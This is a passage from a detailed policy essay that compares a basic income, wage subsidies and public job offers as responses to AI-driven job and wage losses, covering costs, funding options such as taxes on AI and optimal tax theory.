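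FitzRoy and Jin worked out a British example in more detail. A full-time minimum-wage job pays £16,000 a year, and local authorities offer full-time work at £12,000 to anyone who wants it. Everybody also gets a basic income of £6,000, and a 33.3% tax applies to all income, including the basic income. Someone without work has £4,000 after tax. Taking the public job raises this to £12,000, which is above the poverty line for a single adult, and taking the minimum-wage job raises it to £14,652. The extra £2,652 is the incentive to look for ordinary employment.

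Offering public jobs alongside a basic income fills the gap that a wage subsidy leaves when a job disappears. As with a wage subsidy, people must work to receive the pay, but the government also supplies the job, so the scheme can reach people whom no private employer would hire. FitzRoy and Jin suggest work such as helping elderly people stay in their homes, childcare and the upkeep of parks and roads. Those who missed hours would lose pay or face suspension but keep the basic income, so FitzRoy and Jin do not regard the offer as forced labour for benefits. They think a somewhat higher public wage could replace the minimum wage. If the job paid £10,000 after tax, a worker would have £14,000 with the basic income, almost the £14,140 that a minimum-wage worker kept under the tax rules of the time.

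The scheme's main weakness is that local authorities may not be able to run it. FitzRoy and Jin say the biggest unknown is how many people would accept the offer. If too many did, councils could run out of useful tasks or start competing with private firms. Germany's "one-euro jobs", which gave long-term unemployed people temporary work for €1 an hour, reduced their later chances of finding a job. FitzRoy and Jin attribute this to a lack of training and promise better training in their own scheme, which they would judge by the quality of its services and by promotion within the public sector. Their scheme could still have the same effect if its jobs do not lead to other work.

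### Politicians and AI companies in 2026

Some people who used to dismiss a basic income have recently become interested in it. At a government digital summit in early November 2026, a journalist asked the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whether Germany would need one if AI destroyed jobs. Merz replied that he had always been somewhat reserved on the subject and saw many drawbacks, but expected AI to change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took this as a hint of sympathy, though his words were more guarded. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, reports that Merz thinks the idea deserves serious consideration, which is a stronger claim than his quoted reply supports.

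Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said in March that an unconditional basic income could be part of the solution. By October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also wants to tax AI revenue, but would spend the money on retraining and reorganising the labour market.

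In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes starting with better statistics and incentives to keep people employed. These include tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which pays workers the difference when they have to move to a lower-paid job. Amodei would go on to long-term income support for a large part of the workforce only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. This support could be a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

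Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties this sequence to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends measures such as wage insurance and retention incentives. At 10%, it prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance, and it lists basic income as a possibility only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. This order fits job loss better than low pay. Azar and colleagues found wages falling in occupations exposed to AI without any detectable change in employment, and a policy that waited for unemployment to rise would miss these wage losses. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, because people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse.

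Wage insurance would help only some of these people. An office worker whose pay falls from $30 to $20 an hour could receive up to $10 an hour from it, while Glasner and Ozimek's subsidy would pay nothing. Someone who has earned $9 an hour for years has no higher past wage to insure, but would receive another $5.60 an hour from the subsidy. Neither scheme would pay a graduate who is looking for a first job.

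## What the schemes would cost and who would pay

Population and wage figures give a rough idea of how much more a basic income would cost than a wage subsidy. The estimates below assume that the schemes don't change anyone's working hours or pay.

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. In 2024, 73.1 million Americans, or 21.5% of the population, were under 18, according to Census Bureau figures in Trade and Industry Development's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States and Half of U.S. Counties* (2025). That leaves about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion a year, and paying $6,000 would cost $1.6 trillion.

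The federal government collected $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that pace, it would collect about $5.2 trillion over the full year. The $12,000 payment would cost 61% of that, and the $6,000 payment 31%. Glasner told the podcast host Katie Gatti Tassin that the EITC costs a little under $70 billion a year. Even the $6,000 payment would cost about 23 times as much.

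### Gross and net cost

Opponents of a basic income usually quote its gross cost. Supporters reply that most people would pay much of the money back in tax, so they quote the net cost, which is the amount that moves from people who lose to people who gain after counting both the payment and the new taxes. The two figures can be very different. An example is a country of five adults who each receive $12,000, paid for by a flat tax of 30% on earnings.

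| Earnings | Basic income | Tax at 30% | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $16,000 | $12,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | −$3,000 |
| $94,000 | $12,000 | $28,200 | −$16,200 |

The gross cost is $60,000 and the net cost is $19,200. With a negative income tax on the same schedule, only the $19,200 would appear in the government's budget.

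The tax rate is 30% whether the cost is counted gross or net, because it equals the $12,000 payment divided by average earnings of $40,000. The rate follows from the gross cost, so the gross figure is the better guide to how much people keep of an extra dollar, while the net figure is the better guide to how much the scheme redistributes. Opponents who treat the whole $3.2 trillion as a loss to taxpayers ignore the $12,000 that each taxpayer gets back. Supporters who quote the net cost as if a correspondingly small tax could fund the scheme understate the tax rate it needs.

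*A Negative Income Tax for the 21st Century* (Jarow, 2020) used 2018 data to estimate that a negative income tax in the United States would have a net cost of $855 billion a year. Every adult would be guaranteed $13,000, reduced by 33 cents for each dollar of income, so the payment would reach zero at an income of about $39,400. Paying the full $13,000 to each of the roughly 250 million adults at the time would have cost about $3.25 trillion gross, nearly four times as much.

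Cost estimates, including four earlier ones that Jarow collected for similar schemes, range from $539 billion to $1.09 trillion. Much of the spread comes from differences in the withdrawal rate. Philip Harvey's estimate of $1.09 trillion, in 2002 dollars, used a rate of only 25.6%, so payments reached further up the income scale. The cost also depends on whether payments are based on individual or household income. Jarow's scheme uses individual income, so a millionaire's spouse with no earnings would receive the full $13,000.

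### What replacing other programmes would pay for

In *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) estimate that paying every US adult $12,000 a year would have a gross cost of about $3 trillion a year, or 75% of federal spending in 2017. Leaving out people over 65 would cut the cost by about a fifth. That cost is a smaller share of today's budget, mainly because the budget has grown. In 2017, $12,000 was slightly below the poverty line of $12,752 for an adult living alone, and it buys less now.

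Some supporters would fund a basic income by abolishing existing benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein counted about $2.3 trillion a year in transfer programmes, but more than three-quarters of it went on Social Security pensions, Medicare (health insurance for the elderly) and Medicaid (health insurance for the poor). A flat cash payment is a bad substitute for these. The average household with a member over 65 received $17,400 in Social Security and health cover worth $12,900, so if a basic income replaced all transfer programmes, the average senior would lose more than a third of these benefits.

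If those three programmes were kept, abolishing all the others, including the EITC, food stamps and disability benefits, would cover only about a fifth of the cost. Without new taxes, the savings would fund a basic income of roughly $2,400 a year. A single parent with two children who received the maximum EITC of $5,616 in 2017 would have been at least $3,200 worse off, before counting the loss of food stamps.

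Most of the money from a universal basic income would go to people who now get little. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated that existing transfers per person, excluding health insurance and adjusted for household size, averaged $12,600 in households with an elderly member, $8,000 in those with a disabled member, $2,200 in families with children and $500 in households with none of these. An equal payment funded by cutting benefits would therefore shift money from elderly and disabled people to working-age adults without children, and from low earners to people with higher incomes. A $12,000 payment funded by progressive taxes and added to existing benefits would instead be a very large transfer to the poor.

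### The cost of an hourly subsidy

Glasner and Ozimek estimate that roughly 21 million Americans earn less than $16 an hour. Their 80% subsidy would cost $12,800 a year for a full-time worker on $8 an hour and $6,400 for one on $12. The subsidy falls by 80 cents for every extra dollar of pay, so the national cost depends only on these workers' total hours and average wage.

| Average wage of the 21 million | Cost if all work 2,000 hours | Cost if they average 1,500 hours |
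|---|---|---|
| $8 | $269 billion | $202 billion |
| $12 | $134 billion | $101 billion |
| $13 | $101 billion | $76 billion |
| $14 | $67 billion | $50 billion |

The top row is too pessimistic, because many states have minimum wages well above $8. An average of $13 is a reasonable guess, which gives a cost of $76 billion to $101 billion a year, between the current cost of the EITC and 1.5 times that. The count of 21 million is based on hourly wages that include tips and overtime. A subsidy based on the employer's basic rate alone would reach more people and cost more.

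This is hard to check against an official or published total. Glasner and Ozimek list the net fiscal cost among the questions they have yet to answer. Glasner has since built a simulator that applies the subsidy to household survey data, but still calls the cost under realistic take-up an open question. When Gatti Tassin asked what the scheme would cost, Glasner gave the amounts per worker.

Those amounts are lower than the costs of the policies that Glasner and Ozimek compare them with, such as steel tariffs at $900,000 for each job created and local business incentives at $196,000. But most of the 21 million already have jobs, so the subsidy's cost per job created would be higher. If a subsidy costing $100 billion drew a million more people into work, it would cost $100,000 per additional job. Unlike a steel tariff, it would also raise the pay of the other 21 million.

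The subsidy's net cost would also be lower than its gross cost, because the Economic Innovation Group would count it as ordinary pay before tax and some of the money would return to the government. For a single parent with two children who works full time at $12 an hour, the subsidy would add $6,400 to earnings but reduce the EITC by about $1,350 under the 2017 schedule. The parent would gain about $5,050, and the government would recover about a fifth of the subsidy.

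### The tax on the worker who gets the subsidy

A tax that funds a basic income reduces what people take home from each hour of work at every wage, while a wage subsidy raises it only for the low-paid. In a combined scheme, some workers who receive the subsidy still take home less per hour than before.

If taxable income averages $40,000 per adult, as in the five-person example, it totals $10.7 trillion for the whole country, and each percentage point of a flat tax raises about $107 billion. A $12,000 basic income needs a rate of 30%, the 80% subsidy needs about 1%, and half of each needs about 15.5%. The table applies these rates to two people who work 2,000 hours a year. The tax applies to all pay, including the subsidy, but not to the basic income. The table leaves out other taxes and benefits.

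| | $12,000 basic income | 80% subsidy | $6,000 and 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax rate | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |
| Worker on $8: take-home pay per hour | $5.60 | $14.26 | $9.46 |
| Worker on $8: income for the year | $23,200 | $28,512 | $24,928 |
| Worker on $20: take-home pay per hour | $14.00 | $19.80 | $16.90 |
| Worker on $20: income for the year | $40,000 | $39,600 | $39,800 |

Before tax, the yearly income of the worker on $8 an hour differs by no more than $800 across the three schemes. After tax, the subsidy alone is worth over $5,000 a year more to this worker than the basic income alone, because the basic income's tax takes $4,800 of their pay. The worker on $20 has about the same yearly income under all three schemes, but keeps $14 of each hour's pay under the basic income and $19.80 under the subsidy. Someone on $30 an hour would pay a net $6,000 a year towards the basic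 income, $600 towards the subsidy or $3,300 towards the combination.

Under the combined scheme, only people who earn less than about $11 an hour take home more per hour than before. Someone on $14 gets a subsidy of 80 cents an hour, pays $2.29 in tax and takes home $12.51. This worker is still better off over the year because of the $6,000 basic income, but has less reason to take an extra shift. To keep hourly take-home pay from falling for people who earn up to $16, a government would need a bigger subsidy, a smaller basic income or a tax that started at a higher wage.

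The worker on $8 also ends $928 below the midpoint between the two separate schemes, because the tax that funds the basic income also applies to the subsidy. Exempting the subsidy from the tax would give this worker another $992 a year and cost the government about $8 billion.

The tax rates depend heavily on what the government taxes. Jarow cites an estimate by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that a 6% tax on all income from labour and capital, without deductions, would raise $1.2 trillion. A 16% tax on that much broader base would pay for the $12,000 basic income. Workers would keep more of each extra dollar they earn, and people who live on dividends and profits would pay more of the cost.

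### The public accounts when wages fall

Automation could both raise government spending and reduce tax revenue. If a full-time worker's wage drops from $12 to $8, the basic income costs the same, but the 30% tax brings in $2,400 less. The 80% subsidy protects the worker best but costs the government most when pay falls, because it pays out another $6,400, though hardly any revenue is lost. The combined scheme worsens the public accounts by about $3,900, of which $3,200 is extra subsidy.

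If all 21 million low-paid workers worked full time, a $1 fall in their average hourly wage would add about $34 billion a year to the cost of the 80% subsidy. This assumes that the national median wage does not change. If every wage in the country fell by 10%, the $16 target would fall with the median, and spending on the subsidy would also fall by 10%.

An across-the-board fall in wages would reduce revenue more. Individual income taxes and social insurance contributions made up 87% of federal receipts in the ten months to July, and corporate income tax less than 7%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that about two-thirds of receipts over seven months were income and payroll taxes withheld at source, mostly from wages. If average taxable income fell by 10%, the flat tax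 funding a $12,000 basic income would have to rise from 30% to 33.3%.

Governments tend to collect less tax when income moves from wages to profits. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 by replacing a clerk with software and keeps it all as profit. The state loses about $16,700 in taxes on the clerk's job and, at the American corporate rate of 21%, gets back $10,500. It may get less, because many large companies pay well below the official rate.

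This has not yet happened on a scale that shows in the American accounts. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that income and payroll taxes drove revenue up over nine months, while corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%. AI could also improve the budget by making the economy grow faster. Third Way's *Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals* cites an estimate from the Budget Lab at Yale that AI will reduce deficits by 0.8% of GDP after the cost of helping workers adjust. That is roughly $250 billion a year at the economy's present size, enough to pay for the 80% subsidy but only about a sixth of the cost of a $6,000 basic income.

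### Taxing something other than wages

If automation shifts income from wages to corporate profits, those profits are the obvious thing to tax. Corporate income tax brings in about $350 billion a year at its 2026 pace. Doubling that revenue would pay for the 80% subsidy three times over, but for only 22% of a $6,000 basic income. Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with capital gains taxes, which would tax investors whose AI shares rise sharply in value. But investors normally owe nothing until they sell their shares, so the revenue could arrive years after wages had fallen.

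Wossnig summarises the main proposals from 2026 to tax the use of AI directly. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax to fund help for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, of the search company DuckDuckGo, preferred a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, reserved for people who lose their jobs. Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

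A fixed charge per token has serious flaws, which Wossnig takes from a reply to Cuban by the writer Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but it is 20 times the price once that drops to 5 cents. Taxing a percentage of revenue avoids both problems, but leaves Friedman's other objection, that a tax on American providers would send customers to foreign ones.

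Even a well-designed levy on AI revenue would raise too little. To collect $100 billion, enough for the 80% subsidy, a 3% levy would require $3.3 trillion a year in AI sales, equal to more than 60% of all federal revenue. If firms replace a dollar of labour with three cents of AI spending, as in *Payrolls to Prompts*, a 10% surcharge on that spending raises 0.3 cents, while the dollar of labour would have raised about 33 cents in tax at the OECD average. The 97 cents the firm saves go to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices, so replacing the lost revenue requires taxing profits or spending.

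A tax on consumption would reach both groups when they spend the money. According to Wossnig, the International Monetary Fund and Brookings prefer broad taxes on capital or consumption to a special tax on AI. Jarow cites estimates that a 10% value added tax would raise between $600 billion and $1.3 trillion in the United States, depending on what it exempted. That could pay for a large part of a $6,000 basic income. But recipients would pay the tax too. If prices rose by the full 10%, a $6,000 payment would buy what about $5,450 buys now.

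Countries that import their AI have a harder problem. If a British insurer pays an American company to use its model, the fee counts as a business cost and reduces the profit that Britain can tax. In Wossnig's simulation, this payment to foreign owners is the lasting gain from automation, and taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens capture little of it. A tax on the AI company's British sales does capture it, as does a tax that Britain deducts from the fee before it leaves the country. In a country that owns the AI, such as the United States, the income stays at home, and progressive taxes on income and wealth can share it out. Wossnig assumes, rather than measures, that these fees stay at about an eighth of output, so the simulation's ranking of taxes is more useful than the amounts it gives.

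Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, look further ahead, to AI that can do every essential task without people. They reason that computers and robots would then be the scarce input to production, because software is easy to copy but the machines that run it are not. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of those machines. Taxes on wages would raise almost nothing, and only a tax on capital, or wider ownership of it, could support everyone else. They favour a basic income that grows with capital income, or "universal basic capital", which gives each person a share of the assets. In their model, labour keeps a stable share of income while AI remains a tool that people use, so the argument for moving the whole tax system on to capital depends on how far automation goes.

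A public wealth fund is another way to spread ownership. The government would hold shares in companies and pay out part of the return, so the fund's income would rise with profits even as wages fell. But a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $2.5 trillion to cover a $100 billion wage subsidy, or $40 trillion to cover a $6,000 basic income. The federal government ran a deficit of $2 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, so it has no surplus to invest. It would have to buy the shares with new taxes or more borrowing, or require companies to hand over shares in place of tax.

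## Tax theory on paying everyone or only those who work

The tax rates of 30% for a $12,000 basic income and 1% for an 80% wage subsidy balance the budget only if nobody changes how much they work. A government choosing between the two schemes needs to know how people would respond and how to compare a gain for one group with a loss for another. Economists use optimal tax theory to deal with both problems together. They look for the schedule of taxes and payments that does the most good, given how people react and how much society values an extra dollar for each person.

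The main obstacle is that the government can observe what people earn but not what they are able to earn. Someone who earned $16,000 last year may have worked full time at $8 an hour or for eight weeks at $50 an hour. If officials knew what each person could earn, they could charge able people a fixed amount, which would not reduce the reward for working an extra hour. They have to tax earnings instead, so a person who could earn a lot can get the treatment meant for low earners by working less.

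James Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, put this problem into a form economists could solve. People in his model differ in the wage they can earn and choose how much to work, and the government sets a tax for every level of earnings. As Saez (2002) recounts in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs*, Mirrlees proved that the marginal tax rate should never be negative in this model, which rules out a credit that grows with earnings, like the EITC. Simulations of the model from 1990 and 2001 produced very high tax rates on the lowest earnings. The best policy in the model is then a negative income tax with a large guarantee that the government withdraws quickly as earnings rise.

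There is a reason for high rates on low earners, even in a scheme to help the poor. If the government withdraws $5,000 of the guarantee over the first $10,000 of earnings, it recovers $5,000 from everyone who earns more than that, and their reward for an extra hour does not change. Only people below $10,000 face the high rate, and little output is lost if they work less. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* cautions that such models are meant to clarify the argument between equality and efficiency, not to give a finance ministry rates to adopt.

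### Choosing only whether to work

Mirrlees's model focuses on how much people work and largely leaves out the choice of whether to work at all. For many low-paid people, whether to work is the main choice, because a short shift can cost as much in travel and childcare as a long one, and employers often insist on a minimum number of hours. In 1980 the economist Peter Diamond developed a model with fixed hours and wages, in which people decide only whether to work. Negative tax rates can be optimal in this model. Almost no one took up the idea until Saez expressed it in quantities that researchers can measure.

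For a low-paid job, which the formula labels 1, the best schedule satisfies

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀) = (1 − *g*₁) / *η*₁

Here *T*₁ is the net tax on a person in the job and *T*₀ the net tax on a person without work. A negative value means the person receives money from the government on net. Income after taxes and payments is *c*₁ in the job and *c*₀ out of work. The welfare weight *g*₁ is the value society places on one more dollar for a worker in this job, relative to a dollar of public money. The participation elasticity *η*₁ (eta) is the percentage rise in the number of people who take the job when the gap between *c*₁ and *c*₀ widens by 1%.

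The sign of the left side depends only on *g*₁. If *g*₁ is above 1, the left side is negative, so people in the job should receive more from the government than people without work, and if it is below 1, they should receive less. The elasticity determines the size of the difference.

The example here is a job that pays $16,000 a year (full-time work at $8 an hour). The gain from taking it, *c*₁ − *c*₀, is $16,000 minus the difference in tax, *T*₁ − *T*₀, so the formula has one unknown. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that people without work receive $5,000.

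| Participation elasticity of 0.5 | *g*₁ = 1.2 | *g*₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − *g*₁) / *η*₁ | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tax on taking the job, *T*₁ − *T*₀ | −$10,667 | $2,667 |
| Gain from taking the job, *c*₁ − *c*₀ | $26,667 | $13,333 |
| Participation tax rate | −67% | 17% |
| Income without work | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Income in the job | $31,667 | $18,333 |

A weight of 1.2 gives the job a subsidy of about $10,700, and a weight of 0.9 gives it a tax of about $2,700. The formula sets only the difference between the net payments to workers and non-workers. The payment to non-workers depends on the budget and on the weight society gives them. The first column therefore shows a combined scheme that pays everyone $5,000 and adds $10,667 for holding the job. In the second column, the low-paid worker keeps only $2,333 of the $5,000, as under a negative income tax.

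The subsidy stops at $10,667 because the cost of subsidizing the new workers it draws in would cancel the benefit of raising it further. If 1,000 people hold the job and each gets another $100, the government spends $100,000. At a weight of 1.2, this is worth $120,000 to society, a gain of $20,000. But the extra $100 also widens the gap between working and not working by 0.375%, which brings in about 1.9 more workers. They cost $10,667 each, or $20,000 in total, which cancels the gain. With a smaller subsidy, each new worker would cost less, so raising it would still be worthwhile. The new workers themselves gain very little, because people who take a job for the last $100 were almost indifferent to taking it.

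The weights depend on the schedule. A worker whose income has risen to $31,667 is less needy, so *g*₁ may fall below 1.2, and the subsidy should then be smaller. Saez also shows that the weights average 1 across the population if people's decisions to work don't depend on how rich they are. A society that cares about the low-paid will then usually give them a weight above 1, even if it cares still more about people with nothing. But if it cares almost only about the worst off, every weight except the non-workers' may fall below 1, and the subsidy then disappears.

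*Optimal Taxation in the Extensive Model* points out that a person who can only accept or refuse a full-time job responds to the participation tax rate, not to the tax on the next dollar earned.

### Choosing how much to work as well

Wage subsidies look less attractive when people can move between better-paid and worse-paid jobs as well as in and out of work. Suppose the government pays $6,000 to a person without a job and $3,000 to a worker earning $16,000, and collects $4,000 from a worker earning $30,000. If it slightly raises the payment for the $16,000 job, it saves about $3,000 for each person who takes that job from outside the workforce, but loses about $7,000 for each person who moves down from the $30,000 job. One person moving down therefore cancels out the savings from more than two new workers.

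Saez derived a second formula for the case in which people respond only in this way, moving to the next job up or down:

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀) = (*g*₀ − 1)*h*₀ / (*ζ*₁*h*₁)

The shares of adults without work and in the low-paid job are *h*₀ and *h*₁, and *ζ*₁ (zeta) is the percentage rise in the number of people in that job when it pays 1% more relative to not working. The weight on low-paid workers no longer appears. The job is subsidized only if *g*₀, the weight on people without work, is less than 1. This means society cares less about a dollar for non-workers than about a dollar for the average person, which is a much harsher view than merely preferring the working poor.

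In a country where 15% of adults have no job, 20% hold the $16,000 job, the weight on non-workers is 1.6 and *ζ*₁ is 1, the low-paid job should be taxed about $5,000. The same country could also have a weight of 1.2 on low-paid workers, and the first formula would then give the job a subsidy of $10,667.

Real people respond in both ways, so Saez combined the two models and simulated them using the 1996 earnings of Americans aged 18 to 60. In the simulation, the government had to raise $5,000 per adult for other spending. The results below assume that the value of an extra dollar halves when a person's income doubles. The hours elasticity is the percentage by which a low-paid worker's earnings rise when the share they keep of an extra dollar earned rises by 1%.

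| Participation elasticity | Hours elasticity | Guarantee | Average tax rate, $0–$6,000 | Average tax rate, $6,000–$15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | $9,900 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $7,300 | 37% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | $5,400 | −23% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.25 | $4,500 | −8% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | $4,000 | −2% | 42% |

When people respond to taxes only by changing how many hours they work, the best policy is a large guarantee and a steep tax. If the decision to work at all responds very strongly, the best policy subsidizes the first $6,000 of earnings instead of taxing it, but this subsidy nearly vanishes as the response in hours grows. Every row of the table still includes a guarantee for people who do not work.

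Saez considered the second row the most plausible given the evidence at the time. He described the policy it implies as a sizeable negative income tax that leaves roughly the first $5,000 of earnings untaxed. That description understates the tax, since the average rate on the first $6,000 is 37%. In the rows with an elasticity of 1, less than 3% of adults are out of work, which Saez called unrealistic.

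The society's values matter as much as the elasticities. If it values an extra dollar one-sixteenth as much when a person's income doubles, the guarantee rises above $11,000, and the first $6,000 of earnings is taxed at 54% even with a participation elasticity of 1. If the society cares little about redistribution, the same elasticity gives a guarantee of only $540 and a subsidy of 5%. That is slightly less than the 8% in the fourth row of the table, so as concern for the poor grows, the subsidy first rises a little and then disappears.

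Saez also compared the results with American policy. The mix of EITC, cash welfare and food stamps for single mothers came close to the second row. Adults without children got very little support, and nothing in the model justifies this gap.

### Kasy's case against the subsidy

Kasy reaches the opposite conclusion to Saez by starting from Mirrlees. In Kasy's example, the government gives Katy and Jess, who have low-paid jobs, $7.50 a week each, and gives nothing to Eric, who has no job. It then cuts their payments to $7 each and gives Eric the dollar it saves. Jess, who has an elderly relative to look after, decides the job is no longer worth it. The government saves the extra $6 she got for working, and can pay Jess and Eric $4 each while still spending $15 in total. Economists often compare redistribution to a leaky bucket, because some money is lost on the way to the poor. Kasy calls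 this a "magic bucket", because more reaches the poor than the subsidised workers gave up.

The example leaves out taxpayers. A larger payment to people without work may also lead someone earning $30,000 to stop working, and the government would lose that person's tax. Kasy accepts this in a footnote but says Saez's result requires high earners to be much more likely to stop working than low earners. Saez's condition does not require this, because a weight above 1 on low-paid workers is enough when people choose only whether to work. The simulations that produced a subsidy also assumed that taxes and benefits do not affect whether people earning above $20,000 work.

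Kasy has better support from a 2010 paper by Jacquet, Lehmann and Van der Linden, which studied optimal marginal tax rates when taxes affect both whether people work and how much. According to Kasy, they found that negative marginal rates are never optimal for realistic responses. This counts against a credit like the EITC that grows with each dollar earned. It does not rule out every wage subsidy, because a government could pay a fixed $3,000 to anyone with a job and tax all earnings from the first dollar. Low earners would then have a negative participation tax rate, but no worker would face a negative marginal rate. Jacquet and colleagues note that negative participation tax rates may be optimal.

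Kasy's premise that people with no earnings are at least as needy as the working poor is a serious objection to a wage subsidy alone. It is a weaker objection to a subsidy combined with a basic income, because Saez's formula can support a subsidy even if society values a dollar to non-workers more than a dollar to low-paid workers.

Kasy's more basic objection is that subsidies push down wages, including those of workers who do not qualify, whereas Saez holds wages fixed. As a rough adjustment, suppose employers capture 30 cents of each subsidy dollar and society gives their owners a weight of 0.4. A dollar spent on workers with a weight of 1.2 is then worth 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.96. Because this is below 1, the case for the subsidy no longer holds. Kasy acknowledges that a high enough minimum wage would keep more of the money with workers. The subsidy may also fail in a recession if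 there are few vacancies, because the people it encourages to look for work may take jobs that others would have had.

Kasy also accuses supporters of the EITC of a double standard. When a tax makes rich people work less, economists assume those people know what is good for them and count only the lost revenue. But when a subsidy makes poor people work more, many economists treat the extra work as a benefit in itself. In standard theory it isn't, because someone who takes a job only for the subsidy is barely better off than before.

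The usual reply is that a job can be worth more to a person than its pay. Saez mentions, for example, that long unemployment may erode people's skills and lower their later wages. People who don't foresee this will turn down jobs they would later be glad to have taken, which strengthens the case for a subsidy.

### The same subsidy for every hour

In a 1999 dissertation, the Belgian politician and scholar Frank Vandenbroucke included the value of work itself in a model of basic income and wage subsidies. *Basic Income versus Working Subsidies* (Groot and van der Veen, 2000) explains the model in plain terms. The government can observe hours as well as earnings. It taxes all earnings at one rate, *t*, and can use the money for a basic income, *B*, and a subsidy of *s* for every hour worked. A person with an hourly wage of *w* who works *L* hours receives *B* + [(1 − *t*)*w* + *s*]*L*.

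In Vandenbroucke's model, the government aims to give the least productive workers, who earn the lowest wages, the best possible choice between income and free time. It holds people responsible for how much they choose to work but not for how much an hour of their work is worth, which depends heavily on talent and upbringing.

A small example, built on the model's assumptions, suggests that the highest affordable basic income would not do this. Half the workers produce $10 an hour and half produce $30, and workers in each group average 100 hours a year for every dollar of hourly pay after tax and subsidy. All four policies below balance the budget. The last four columns give a $10 worker's yearly income at different numbers of hours worked.

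| Tax rate | Subsidy per hour | No work | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $12,500 | $15,000 | $17,500 | $22,500 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $11,250 | $16,250 | $21,250 | $31,250 |
| 100% | $15 | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 | $37,500 |
| 100% | $20 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The "no work" column shows the basic income, and $12,500 is the most this economy can pay. Of the four policies, the first is best for a person who does not work, the second for someone who works 500 hours, the third for someone who works 1,000 and the last for someone who works 2,000. Economists call such policies undominated, because no other affordable policy leaves the least productive workers at least as well off at every number of hours and better off at some. Many other combinations lie between the first and the last.

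Moving from the first policy to the second costs especially little. A non-worker loses $1,250 a year, and a low-paid worker's hourly pay after tax and subsidy doubles from $5 to $10. In response, low-paid workers double their hours from 500 to 1,000, and their extra output helps pay for their higher income. Workers who produce $30 an hour still keep $15, because the subsidy exactly offsets the extra tax.

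If all these policies are undominated, the government needs another reason to choose between them. Vandenbroucke thought it would have to take a public view of what work does to people. One such view, which Groot and van der Veen call "productivist", holds that the self-respect, company and challenge of a job nearly make up for the lost free time. The low-paid then do best when they earn the most, so the government should choose wage subsidies. On the opposite view, full-time work causes stress and burnout and leaves too little time for children and elderly relatives, so the government should choose a high basic income. Either choice is somewhat paternalist, because officials are judging how good work is for other people.

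Van der Veen (2004), in *Basic Income versus Wage Subsidies*, examined several other standards a government might use to choose between the policies. Most were compatible with the policy that has no basic income, or favoured it, and ruled out the one with the highest basic income. The policy without a basic income has one clear advantage in fairness, because everyone gets the same reward for an hour's work. In the example, workers who produce $10 and workers who produce $30 all take home $20.

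This result deserves more attention because van der Veen had argued, with Groot, for the highest feasible basic income. But he stresses that the model has limited realism, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. A 100% tax would leave a surgeon and a hospital porter with the same hourly pay, so people would have no financial reason to train as surgeons. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's productivity is fixed and that everyone takes the best-paid job they can do. The government would also need reliable records of hours worked. If it could observe only earnings, it could not use the three policies with an hourly subsidy, and only basic income would remain. The more moderate policy in the second row would discourage training less than the extremes would, although its 75% tax is still very high.

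### Whether people who don't work should be paid

Philippe Van Parijs, whose book *Real Freedom for All* (1995) is the best-known philosophical defence of basic income, would reject choosing a row according to the merits of work. *Basic income versus fairness* (Germain, 2024) traces the dispute to an exchange between Van Parijs and the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that society should arrange inequalities to benefit the worst off, but denied that this obliged it to feed surfers in Malibu. He argued in 1988 that the surfers have so much leisure that they are not among the worst off. Van Parijs answered in 1991 that the state should not take sides on what makes a good life. A basic income lets anyone, including the worst off, have as much leisure as they want.

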